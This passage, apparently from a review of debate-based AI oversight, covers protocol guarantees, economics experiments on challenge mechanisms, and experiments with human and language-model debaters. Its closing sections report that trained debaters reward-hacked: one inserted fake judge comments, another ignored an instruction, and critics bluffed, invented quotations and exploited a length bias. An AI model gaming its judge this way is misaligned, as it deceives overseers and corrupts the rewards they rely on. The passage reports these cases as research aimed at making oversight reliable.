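If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 papers qualify, so at least 17 of his 66 don't. If the challenger picks one of the 66 at random, she has at least a 17/66 (about 26%) chance of finding a false entry. She doesn't need to know which entries are false, and she can ignore the other 33 papers.

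Now suppose he says that only 50 of the 99 papers qualify. One false entry is enough to make the main claim wrong, and checking one entry at random would find it only 2% of the time. To be sure, she would have to check all 50. The protocol lets her object to the split instead.

| Papers claimed in support | False entries needed if the main claim is wrong | Chance that one random check finds a false entry | ρ |
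| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The judge can check an even smaller share of the argument when the subclaims are themselves split. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels, the complete argument has 99³ = 970,299 final subclaims. If ρ is 4 at every level, a false claim leads to a false subclaim at least a quarter of the time at each level, so a single run through all three levels exposes a false main claim with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64. Repeating the run 191 times exposes it more than 95% of the time, and the judge checks only about one in 5,000 of the final subclaims.

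### How the challenger chooses

The same method works for other ways of combining subclaims. Call a set of subclaims decisive if changing the claimant's answers to all of them would reverse the main answer. The challenger gives each subclaim a weight *t*ᵢ of at least 0 so that every decisive set has a total weight of at least 1. Among all such weightings, she chooses the one with the smallest overall total. Mathematicians call this total the fractional block sensitivity, and the protocol sets a limit on it. She then picks subclaim *i* with probability

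*t*ᵢ / (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*_*q*).

Suppose the claimant's main answer is wrong. His answers to the subclaims must imply it, or he loses at once. The correct answers would give the opposite result, so the subclaims he answered falsely form a decisive set. The weights in that set total at least 1, so if all the weights total ρ, she picks a falsely answered subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. For the 66 papers, each weight is 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

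The July 2026 version of the prover-estimator paper shows that this total equals ρ in the stability condition. In that condition, ρ measures how thinly an estimator can spread errors that reverse the main answer, while the weights measure how well a random search can find such errors. The two quantities are equal by a standard theorem about linear optimisation.

The challenger can prove that a split is too sensitive. For the claim about 50 papers, she can list 50 separate ways to overturn it, each involving a different paper. A dishonest challenger can't construct such a list for a stable argument, so she can't use this objection to reject every argument.

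Li and colleagues point out that the challenger needs to understand how the argument fits together, but not which subclaims are true. A judge with a computer could calculate the weights and draw the subclaim without her, at least when the rule for combining subclaims is simple. A challenger who wanted to protect the claimant then couldn't steer the debate towards a subclaim she knew was true.

The repeated checks rely on an accurate judge. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true subclaims, an honest claimant who must pass all 191 checks will fail at least one about 85% of the time. The organisers could instead rule against a claimant only if he fails too many checks. An honest claimant would fail about 1% of them, and a dishonest one with ρ = 4 and three levels would fail at least 2.5%. Telling these rates apart with 95% confidence takes about 760 checks, and a dishonest claimant may still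 steer his argument towards subclaims that the judge tends to get wrong.

### What implementation theorists would make of the guarantees

The two protocols rely on the same kind of stability but offer different guarantees.

| | Prover-estimator debate | October 2026 protocol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equilibrium | Stackelberg, with the prover committing first | Dominant strategies |
| What the challenger has to know | The prover's whole strategy | The structure of the argument |
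| Where the guarantee holds | On average over a set of questions | On every question with a stable argument |
| Minimum reward or chance of detection | Honest prover's average reward is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) | Each run catches a liar with a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d* |

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy, and the other sees it and chooses a best reply. The prover must commit first because the proof constructs the estimator for a particular prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating this order in training by updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. If each of the two conditions for completeness fails on at most a fraction ε of the questions, and η and the players' departures from best play are small enough, then the prover answers less than a fraction 5ε of the questions wrongly in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium.

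Implementation theorists would probably see some strength in this result, because prover-estimator debate still works whatever strategy the prover commits to. In the sale described earlier, commitment would make the buyer's empty threat to refuse the offer credible, which would ruin the sale. The requirement that every equilibrium give good answers also resembles full implementation.

They would be less happy with a guarantee that holds only on average, because even virtual implementation has to work in every state. If ε is 1%, a prover could give the wrong answer to the same 4% of questions every time, and those could be the most dangerous ones. A developer would have to show separately that such errors are tolerable. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* requires the developer to argue that the system can't cause unacceptable outcomes at the error rate that training has achieved.

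The October protocol avoids both the commitment and the average. Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both sides. This is true for a claimant with a stable argument, because an honest claimant wins whatever the challenger does. It is only approximately true for the challenger. In a single run, a challenger who knows which subclaim is false does better by going straight to it than by picking at random. After enough runs, picking at random wins almost every time, so the extra knowledge helps her very little.

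Their theorems also imply full implementation in Nash equilibrium whenever the claimant has a stable argument for the right answer. He can guarantee a win by being honest, so he must win with certainty in every equilibrium. If he sometimes gave a wrong answer, the challenger could switch to picking at random and catch him at least 1/ρ^*d* of those times. She would then win some debates instead of none, so no equilibrium can include a wrong answer.

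This argument doesn't depend on what the challenger believes about the subclaims. In Aghion and colleagues' model, the seller stopped challenging because she trusted an honest buyer's word over her own signal. A challenger who picks subclaims at random doesn't rely on a signal, so the claimant's reputation gives her no reason to let a claim stand.

### True claims that cannot win

Both protocols achieve this by rejecting some true claims. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers qualify, an honest claimant who says so loses under any limit on ρ below 50. He can't win by arguing that most papers don't qualify either, because he would have to list at least 50 that fail, and at least one entry would be false. If he lists exactly 50, the split is again too sensitive. If he lists more, repeated checks will eventually catch him.

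The claimant's loss therefore doesn't show that the opposite answer is right. The claimant may have lied, or told the truth about a question with no stable argument. Implementation theorists would say the protocol implements a more modest rule, which gives the right answer when a stable argument exists and no verdict otherwise.

Mathematical proofs raise the same problem as close votes. Every step in a proof usually has to be correct, so a split into ten steps has a ρ of 10. A thousand-step proof, split ten ways at each of three levels, then needs on the order of 10³ = 1,000 checks, as many as the proof has steps. The organisers can raise the limit on ρ to allow the proof, but then they save no checks. The same applies to the honest proof in Barnes and Christiano's primality example.

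The losses matter less where evidence accumulates, as in a medical question on which a large majority of 99 trials agree. It would take empirical work to find out how many of the questions people would want AI systems to answer have arguments of this kind. Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural when each step depends on fuzzy human judgement, because people should be suspicious anyway of an argument that fails if a single judgement changes.

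### Why better rules alone won't help much

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. They treat human judgement as a black box, as in doubly-efficient debate. They then combine the challenger and the judge into a single checker, show it the entire tree of subclaims, and let it choose each question after hearing the previous answers. If every split has a ρ of at least the stated value, a checker that gives the right verdict with probability 1 − ε must ask at least

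(1 − 2ε) × ρ^*d*

questions. With ρ = 4, three levels and 95% reliability, that is at least 58 questions.

To see why, take a true claim and count how often the checker asks about each final subclaim. If it asks *m* questions in total, they can't cover everything well. The proof shows that there is always a set of final subclaims that would reverse the main answer if they were false, and that the checker touches with a probability of at most *m*/ρ^*d*. Now imagine a second world in which exactly those subclaims are false. The right verdict has changed, but the checker can notice only if it happens to ask about one of them. (The proof assumes that no two final subclaims put the same question to the judge.)

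This limit applies to each argument separately, not only to the worst case. Questions that the challenger asks while preparing, for instance by consulting a model of human opinion, also count toward it. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge answers only one question, but here the debaters would first have to work through all *q*^*d* subclaims.

Further progress therefore requires knowing more about either the subclaims or human judgement. In the dispute over the million-step program, for instance, the challenger knew which half was faulty. The October protocol does not use such knowledge, and Li and colleagues ask whether a better protocol could exploit the challenger's ability to solve the same problems as the claimant. An obfuscated argument is designed to defeat this ability, so a protocol that relied on it would need a way to tell when the challenger no longer knew which subclaims were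 faulty.

The alternative is to open the black box, as *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) does with one prover and no opponent. The paper cites an earlier proof that single-prover systems can't efficiently verify every computation that consults a black box, because the result may depend on every answer the box gives. It then identifies two cases in which verification works.

One single-prover protocol requires the computation to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small fraction of the answers are wrong. If it can tolerate errors in 5% of the answers, the verifier needs to ask only some multiple of 20 questions, because 1/0.05 is 20. Li and colleagues show that this robustness implies a limit on ρ, so it is a special case of their own condition. Their protocol can build the argument as the debate proceeds, however, whereas the single-prover version needs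 the whole computation in advance. Since a single prover can handle robust computations, it is less clear how much an opponent adds when the argument is stable.

The other case assumes that the black box follows a low-degree polynomial, and it doesn't need robustness. A false version of this kind of formula is wrong almost everywhere. For example, two different polynomials of degree 10 in one variable agree at no more than 10 points, so a check at a random point among a million will nearly always tell them apart. In the protocol that uses this property, the verifier consults the black box only once.

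A database can be rewritten in this form, but human judgement has no known formula, and the method needs answers at points between meaningful questions. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could adapt such methods to human judgement, because that would amount to reading the code behind that judgement. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about how people's judgements relate to one another would be enough.

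## Laboratory experiments: how people use the right to challenge

The guarantees described so far assume that players find their best replies and, often, that they trust others to do the same. Economists have tested both assumptions by paying people to play challenge mechanisms. They are interested partly because much of contract theory assumes that two parties can both know a fact but be unable to prove it to a court. *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014) explains that challenge mechanisms would undermine this assumption if they worked as predicted. Yet such mechanisms are rare in real contracts.

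### The sale in the laboratory

*The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 348 students at the University of Melbourne used a version of the buyer and seller mechanism. The item was worth 70 points to the buyer if its quality was high and 20 if it was low, and ten points were worth one Australian dollar. If the seller accepted the buyer's report, the buyer paid half the value he had announced, either 35 or 10 points.

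If she challenged him, he paid a fine of 25 and was offered the item at a new price, which was 25 if he had announced "low" and 75 if he had announced "high". If he accepted, she received both the price and the fine. If he refused, she also paid 25 and nobody got the item. Unlike the seller in the earlier example, she could challenge a report of "high" too. The payoffs for a high-quality item are as follows.

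| What happens | Buyer | Seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer announces "high", no challenge | 35 | 35 |
| Buyer announces "high", challenge, buyer accepts at 75 | −30 | 100 |
| Buyer announces "high", challenge, buyer refuses | −25 | −25 |
| Buyer announces "low", no challenge | 60 | 10 |
| Buyer announces "low", challenge, buyer accepts at 25 | 20 | 50 |
| Buyer announces "low", challenge, buyer refuses | −25 | −25 |

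A buyer who lies and is challenged does better to accept the offer of 75 than to refuse it, so the seller should challenge him. The buyer should therefore expect 20 from lying and 35 from honesty. A buyer who truthfully announces "high" would refuse the offer, so the seller should not challenge him.

Participants kept the same role for 20 rounds and changed partners after each one. Before each round, the buyer and the seller each drew a ball from a container, red for high quality and blue for low. For ten rounds, the colour always matched the quality. For the other ten, the experimenters added a few balls of the wrong colour, so each party's private signal was wrong 5% or 10% of the time.

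| How often | No errors | 5% errors | 10% errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyers with a "high" signal announced "low" | 30.8% | 45.9% | 52.2% |
| Sellers with a "high" signal challenged "low" | 93.4% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Sellers with a "low" signal challenged "low" | 4.8% | 20.7% | 18.8% |
| Buyers with a "low" signal who announced "low" accepted the offer when challenged | 2.4% | 27.7% | 30.2% |

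Without errors, the last two stages went almost exactly as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged most lies and only 4.1% of truthful "high" reports, and more than 90% of the liars they challenged accepted the offer. Buyers told the truth 97% of the time when quality was low, but they lied almost a third of the time when it was high, and still did so about a quarter of the time in the last four rounds.

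### Buyers who feared a false challenge

These lies lowered the buyers' earnings. Given how often sellers actually challenged, an honest buyer with a high-quality item earned about 33 points on average, while a liar who accepted the offer when challenged earned about 23.

To find out what buyers expected, Aghion and colleagues ran a longer version with 90 new participants and paid them for stating their beliefs accurately. On average, buyers thought a truthful "high" report had a 30% chance of drawing a challenge and a lie had a 59% chance. The actual rates were 9% and 85%. A buyer with these beliefs would expect about 17 points from honesty and 37 from lying. At the actual rates, the expected payoffs were about 30 points from honesty and 26 from lying.

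Most of the honest buyers had pessimistic beliefs too. In 73% of the cases where a buyer told the truth, his stated beliefs implied that lying would have paid better, compared with 79% of the cases where he lied. If buyers had always chosen what their beliefs implied would pay better, they would have lied about 76% of the time instead of 53%. Much of the honesty therefore came not from the incentives but from a reluctance to lie, which Kartik, Tercieux and Holden assume in their theory.

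To test whether beliefs caused the lies, Aghion and colleagues changed the rules for another 82 participants so that sellers could not challenge a report of "high". With no errors in the signals, lying fell by 15.6 percentage points. In sessions where the error-free rounds came second, after participants had some experience, the lying rate fell to 7.1%. This is good evidence that fear of a false challenge caused many of the lies. But the simpler mechanism works only when the designer needs information from one party, or when the two parties' preferences always change together. If both parties have something to reveal, the designer can't exempt the reports that people are afraid to make from challenge.

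Buyers did not reliably lose this fear with experience, because a buyer who always lies never finds out how sellers treat honest reports. In the version with 90 participants, about 27% of buyers lied in at least 90% of rounds, including all of the last ten. These buyers told 64% of all lies. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which nobody sees anything that contradicts their beliefs, even though some of those beliefs are wrong.

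The economist Eric Maskin suggested to Aghion and colleagues that people who design their own contract would talk beforehand about how to act under it. This might reassure the buyer, but the participants had no chance to talk.

### One wrong signal in a hundred

Small errors in the signals raised lying by 15 to 21 percentage points, and practice did not reduce it. When another 82 participants played with signals that were wrong only 1% of the time, they lied about as often as people had with 5% errors, and far more than they themselves did once the errors were gone. So the effect that the 2012 theorem describes for arbitrarily small doubts seems to occur in practice when doubts are quite small.

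Errors also made false challenges more attractive. Suppose everyone reports honestly. A buyer with a "low" signal announces "low", is challenged, and infers that the seller's signal was "high". The two signals are equally reliable, so the item is equally likely to be worth 70 or 20, an average of 45, and he should accept the offer at 25. Because the buyer would accept, a seller whose signal was also "low" can earn 50 by challenging him but only 10 by letting the buyer's true report stand.

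A seller gains from a false challenge only if the buyer accepts more than 47% of the time. Buyers with low signals accepted at most 30% of the time, so false challenges lost money on average. Sellers still made four times as many false challenges as they had without errors, although they made only about half as many at the 1% error rate as at the 5% rate.

Buyers were more pessimistic about honesty and more optimistic about lying when there were errors. Without errors, 42% thought a seller with a high signal would always challenge a lie, and 48% thought she would never challenge a truthful "high" report. With errors, these figures fell to 25% and 36%. Lying was still unprofitable given how often sellers actually challenged.

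Doubt about quality explains only part of the lying. At the 10% error rate, lying fell to 27% when sellers couldn't challenge a "high" report, in sessions where the rounds with this restriction came second, so fear of false challenges was also part of the problem there. In the equilibrium that Aghion and colleagues consider most relevant, buyers who care only about money report their signals truthfully, while sellers sometimes challenge true reports. To explain why errors lead buyers to lie, the model must therefore also include buyers willing to lose money to punish a challenger.

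### Anger and the size of the fine

A buyer who has just paid a fine may punish the seller by refusing the offer, even if accepting would make him richer. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that large fines provoke this retaliation even against justified challenges. In Moore and Repullo's theory, the size of the fine does not affect the buyer's choice.

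Aghion and colleagues estimated from the retaliation study's data that buyers would give up between 17 and 46 cents to destroy a dollar of the seller's money after a justified challenge. Revenge cost more than that in their own experiment, because they had chosen payoffs to make it expensive. A buyer who refuses the offer after a lie loses 45 points (he gets −25 instead of 20) and costs the seller 75 (−25 instead of 50), so he pays 60 cents for each dollar he destroys. This is like rejecting an offer of $3.75 in an ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split $10 and the other can reject the split and leave both with nothing. People in similar groups almost never reject an offer that high.

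A larger fine makes revenge cheaper under these rules. Writing *F* for the fine, refusing still costs the buyer 45, but the seller now loses the price of 25, the fine she would have received, and the fine she has to pay. The cost of destroying one point of her money is therefore

45 / (25 + 2*F*).

With a fine of 100, the cost of revenge falls to 20 cents on the dollar, and by these estimates many buyers would take revenge. If sellers challenge every lie, the fine has to exceed 10 to deter lying, because a liar ends up with 45 − *F* and an honest buyer with 35. To keep the cost of revenge above 46 cents on the dollar, the fine has to stay below about 36. This limits the usual advice to make the fine as large as necessary.

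The buyer in the earlier example, with values of 14 and 10 and a fine of 9, could take revenge cheaply. Refusing the offer after a lie reduces his payoff from −1 to −2 and the seller's from 15 to −2, so he pays about 6 cents for each dollar he destroys. His threat to refuse is empty under subgame perfection, but it could become believable if he is angry enough. A seller who expects him to refuse should not challenge a report she knows is false, since she gets 10 by staying silent.

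Fehr and colleagues added a taste for revenge to the theory and found that the revised version explained the behaviour they observed. They used it to design a new mechanism, and they report that this mechanism produced high rates of truth-telling and efficient trade.

### Reasoning back more than a few steps

The sale requires players to look only two steps ahead. Aghion and colleagues chose such a short game because earlier experiments had shown that people do badly when they have to look further ahead.

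Those experiments tested a form of virtual implementation that the economists Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima proposed. Sefton and Yavaş (1996), in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, used a game in which two players each choose red or blue. Each gets 480 points if both choose red and 240 if both choose blue; otherwise they get nothing. The planner wants both to choose blue. This goal makes the test demanding because the players would rather agree on red.

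The mechanism divides the game into equal pieces, and each player submits a list with one colour per piece. Whoever has the earliest red pays a fine of 90, or both pay if they tie. With eight pieces, matching on red in one piece is worth only 60. Even if the other player's list starts with red, a player does better by starting with blue, which gives up 60 but avoids the fine of 90. Once both players know that neither will start with red, the same argument applies to the second piece, then the third, and so on until both lists are entirely blue.

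Sefton and Yavaş tested lists of 4, 8 and 12 pieces, with 30 people for each length, over 14 paid rounds. Longer lists made the mechanism fail, although they should strengthen it. Theory predicts that lists of 8 or 12 pieces will be all blue, but only about one in thirty was all blue in the last seven rounds. People usually chose blue three or four times and then switched to red, however long the list was. With 4 pieces, a match on red is worth more than the fine, so the first step of the argument for blue fails, yet 29 of the 30 lists in the final round were all blue.

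Sefton and Yavaş then had another 90 people play a game in which blue was better for both players but riskier. All-blue lists made up 43% of the total with 4 pieces and 38% with 12, but with 8 pieces they had disappeared by the final round. So longer lists don't always make things worse, although the theory again predicted behaviour poorly.

Taking turns might make the reasoning easier, because players can see what has already happened and work back from the last move. *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction* (Katok, Sefton and Yavas, 2002) tested this with 174 students and lists of ten choices. In half of the sessions, players submitted their lists simultaneously. In the others, they alternated, and the last player to make the choice the planner wanted to discourage paid the fine.

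The predicted outcome occurred in 15% of the simultaneous games and 10% of the games with turns, a difference that could be due to chance. In at least 95% of cases, players avoided choices that were worse whatever the other player did, but they stopped reasoning after a few steps. Practice helped somewhat, and by the final round the predicted outcome occurred in 30% of simultaneous games and 18% of games with turns.

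This kind of failure doesn't explain the lies in the sale. Sellers knew when to challenge and liars knew when to accept, so people could work out the later moves when they reached them, but many buyers didn't trust sellers to do so.

### Reporting at the same time

Chen and colleagues' Simultaneous Report mechanism requires less reasoning from participants. In the team's experiments, it produced more truthful reports and more efficient outcomes than several other mechanisms from the literature. It worked well both when participants knew the state exactly and when they were slightly unsure of it.

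They also tested the mechanism on a two-sided hold-up problem, in which both parties have to invest before they trade and each may invest too little for fear that the other will take the gains. The mechanism led participants to invest efficiently. Participants were also willing to use it when they had a choice, which is relevant to why real contracts so rarely contain challenge mechanisms.

### What would carry over to trained systems

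All the players in these experiments were people, so applying the results to AI systems requires inference. Some causes of failure probably apply to AI systems more than others.

Anger towards an opponent should matter least in debate. Suppose a debater values its own payoff *u* and also gains *k* for each point the opponent loses. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's loss is always equal to *u*, so the debater maximises

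*u* + *ku* = (1 + *k*)*u*.

This ranks every strategy just as *u* does, so a spiteful debater and an indifferent one play the same way. Revenge can matter only when a player can hurt the other by accepting a loss, as the buyer can by refusing the offer. A designer who gives up zero-sum payoffs, for instance to reward the challenger for accepting true claims, would need to check for revenge. Language models learn from human text, which contains plenty of retaliation, although training on the payoffs should weaken a habit that lowers their reward.

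Fear of false challenges depends partly on the rules. An honest buyer in the experiment lost 60 points if the seller falsely challenged him, because he paid the fine and lost the sale. In a debate, an honest claimant wins if the judge correctly rejects a false objection, and so has much less to fear as long as the judge is reliable.

The learning problem behind that fear seems more likely to carry over to AI. Reinforcement learning also adjusts a system's behaviour based on the results of what it tries. Early in training, challengers may attack true and false claims alike, and claimants may learn that honesty is unsafe. If they then stop making honest claims, they won't discover that the challengers have improved. Unlike an economist running an experiment, a developer can require a share of honest answers during training and let the system learn from the results, at least on questions where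 the developer knows the truth.

Doubts about the state are also likely to arise in AI debate, because debaters will often be less than 99% sure of the answer to a hard question. But the participants in the experiment made independent errors, while copies of one model tend to make the same errors. A debate between two different models would therefore be closer to the experiment.

Long chains of reasoning may be less of an obstacle in recursive debate than in the colour game. In the dispute over the million-step program, neither the challenger nor an honest claimant has to reason back from the last round. Only a dishonest claimant has to foresee that a lie will eventually fail, and a trained system can learn that by losing. It may learn slowly, though, since people improved only slightly with practice in one of the colour experiments and hardly at all in the other.

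People's reluctance to lie is the hardest thing to carry over to AI systems. A system trained only to win lacks this reluctance unless it has acquired it elsewhere. If it held the same beliefs as the buyers in the follow-up experiment, it would lie at a rate closer to the 76% that their beliefs implied than to the 53% the experimenters observed.

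## Experiments with human and model debaters

A debate can end in the wrong verdict because the challenger misses the flaw in a false claim, the claimant's reply hides it again, or the judge rules wrongly on the arguments. Most experiments report only how often judges choose the right answer, so it takes some work to tell which stage failed.

What an experiment can test also depends on whether the debaters have anything to gain. In many experiments, the organisers assign each debater a side and tell them to argue well. This tests how useful the arguments are to a judge, but not what a debater would choose to do to win. Only training, in which the verdict changes how the system behaves next time, tests whether the rewards make debaters honest.

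### Physics problems and a target of 90%

In the OpenAI team's 2019 trials, people played both the debaters and the judges. According to *Writeup*, the team settled on problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, which require careful understanding of concepts but little calculation. One problem is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water.) One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one.

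The team wanted questions that judges often got wrong and debaters understood deeply. It had trouble with a question about slinkies, the coiled-spring toys. Videos showed what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could explain why, so there was no argument to test.

At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to many online workers and compare their accuracy with that of judges who saw no argument and judges who read a single explanation of either the right answer or a wrong one. The workers tended to rush, so the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

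Debates often failed at the claimant's reply, because dishonest debaters dodged questions and judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. A dishonest debater could also win by breaking the problem down into claims that might each be true but together led to the wrong answer.

The team replaced the baselines with a target: judges should identify the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. Structured rules made evasion harder, and the team thought cross-examination helped in practice. But Barnes and Christiano found that honest debaters now faced obfuscated arguments, a problem that arises one stage earlier. If a challenger cannot find the flaw in such an argument, the debate never reaches the reply.

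### Stories that the judge cannot read

Later experimenters made the challenger's task easier. Many used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories that take 20 to 45 minutes to read. The debaters have the whole story, but the judge sees only the passages they quote, which serve as hard evidence, like the pixel in the photograph game.

Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues tried longer debates, with members of New York University's debate team arguing in person. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time.

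Judges of the debates were about 84% accurate, roughly ten percentage points more than judges who had a consultant, according to the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. The debates were 68% as long as the consultancy sessions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in consultancy to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence, whereas in a debate an opponent can quote it. However, after months of practice, the judges still confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions.

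In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models and again assigned them sides. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. Judges also did better when the experimenters made both debaters more persuasive. The same year, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton tested weak models as judges of stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, but when they had the same material as the debaters, they did not consistently do better with debate than on their own. Much of debate's earlier success may therefore have come from quotations that gave judges information they lacked.

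Beating consultancy is also a fairly low bar. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes evidence that judges agree more often with a stronger consultant, which makes them less accurate. In one earlier study, the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. If a judge accepts good and bad advice equally often, its accuracy is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%.

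Almost any procedure that gives the judge useful information will beat that.

### Prompted debaters in 2025 and 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and gave it no private text to quote. The debates concerned scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. In five experiments, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading.

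| Judge and procedure | Right before | Right after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate with weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The human judges clearly improved, by 16 points, but they started below 50%, partly because Carro and colleagues deliberately included many people who held false beliefs about the topic. Guessing at random after the debate would have raised their score by almost nine points. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which implies a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance.

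Carro and colleagues also asked some people a related question that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they describe as a benefit that carries over. But their statistical test gives a *p*-value of 1.0, so the rise is no evidence of an effect.

Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, although that drop could be due to chance (*p* = 0.068). When panels of similar judges discussed the case, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, which fits the earlier point that extra judges help only when their mistakes differ.

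*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which debate raised judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. Judges who started with mainstream beliefs gained 15.2% from debate, but sceptics, who had the most to correct, gained only 4.7%. Model judges that imitated particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

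A judge benefits from a challenger only if the challenger notices errors that the judge would miss. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This may explain some of the mixed results for strong model judges, which had less to learn from the debaters. But a larger gap in ability can also make oversight harder. They also cite a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate did best at any given gap, but every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

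Suitable questions are also becoming hard to find. *When does debate help a weak judge?* abandoned several sets of coding and mathematics problems because the answer labels were too often wrong, and others because its models already solved nearly everything. The paper reports strong evidence that debate improves the allocation of rewards. But the researchers agreed with a critic that their version of debate is not adversarial, so it leaves open what happens when a debater gains by misleading the judge.

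### Training debaters to win

Early training experiments rewarded debaters for winning but did not let them choose which answer to defend. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes work at Anthropic in which each debater wrote one long argument and a version of Claude 2 judged the arguments. Training raised the debaters' strength by 100 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means a trained debater would beat an untrained version about 64% of the time. The judge also became more accurate.

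Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained the judge to state its confidence accurately, which made it harder for a lone adviser to exploit. Even with this judge, debate was the only method they tested in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate. But a debater that must defend the false answer half the time can only learn to argue better, not to prefer the truth.

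In 2026, two teams trained debaters that chose their own answers, as the original proposal intended. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report the larger experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Reward hacking means earning high scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model, rather than a person, scores the answers.

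Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. In the baseline, a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and judged whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the trained model played both the claimant, which wrote the solution, and a critic, and the judge read the critique too. The judge voted eight times, and each role's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for the solution gave the claimant 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure progress, except in a third version that rewarded correct answers directly.

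| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, a gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of this gain by treating several attempts at the same problem as independent.

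The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training. Without a critic, the claimant's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments written as if by the judge, and did so in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's own written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

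In one test, Kenton and colleagues told the claimant to give wrong answers. It obeyed at first, but during training it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because correct solutions received more reward. Debate is supposed to have this effect on a claimant, although an instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than a goal the system has learned.

### Challengers who learn to bluff

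The same rewards made the critic less honest. The default prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But confirming a solution lowered its score, and by the end it rarely conceded anything. It pointed out steps the claimant had skipped, but also quibbled about ambiguous wording in the problem.

In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues kept the game balanced by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think that without a restriction like this, debate training will by default teach debaters to exploit the judge. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

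They also tested the claimant's reply as a separate stage. They weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic responded by inventing quotations and claiming that the claimant had misread the question. Adding a rebuttal from the claimant raised accuracy almost to the level of the normal judge with a critic alone, but the rebuttals relied on capital letters and accusations. Preliminary tests with the normal judge found no benefit from the extra stage.

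Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, had similar problems with a smaller model. In one version of their game, the critic had the last word and learned to call the solution correct in its first turn, then wrong in its final turn, when the claimant could no longer answer. In a challenge mechanism, this would be a challenge with no counter-claim.

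The judge in that version increasingly rejected correct solutions, yet the claimant's solutions kept improving. The claimant can improve as long as correct solutions lose less often than wrong ones, even if both usually lose. A developer who wants good answers might therefore tolerate a dishonest critic for a while, but not one so persuasive that right and wrong answers lose equally often. Wells and colleagues trained each version only once and treat the results as preliminary.

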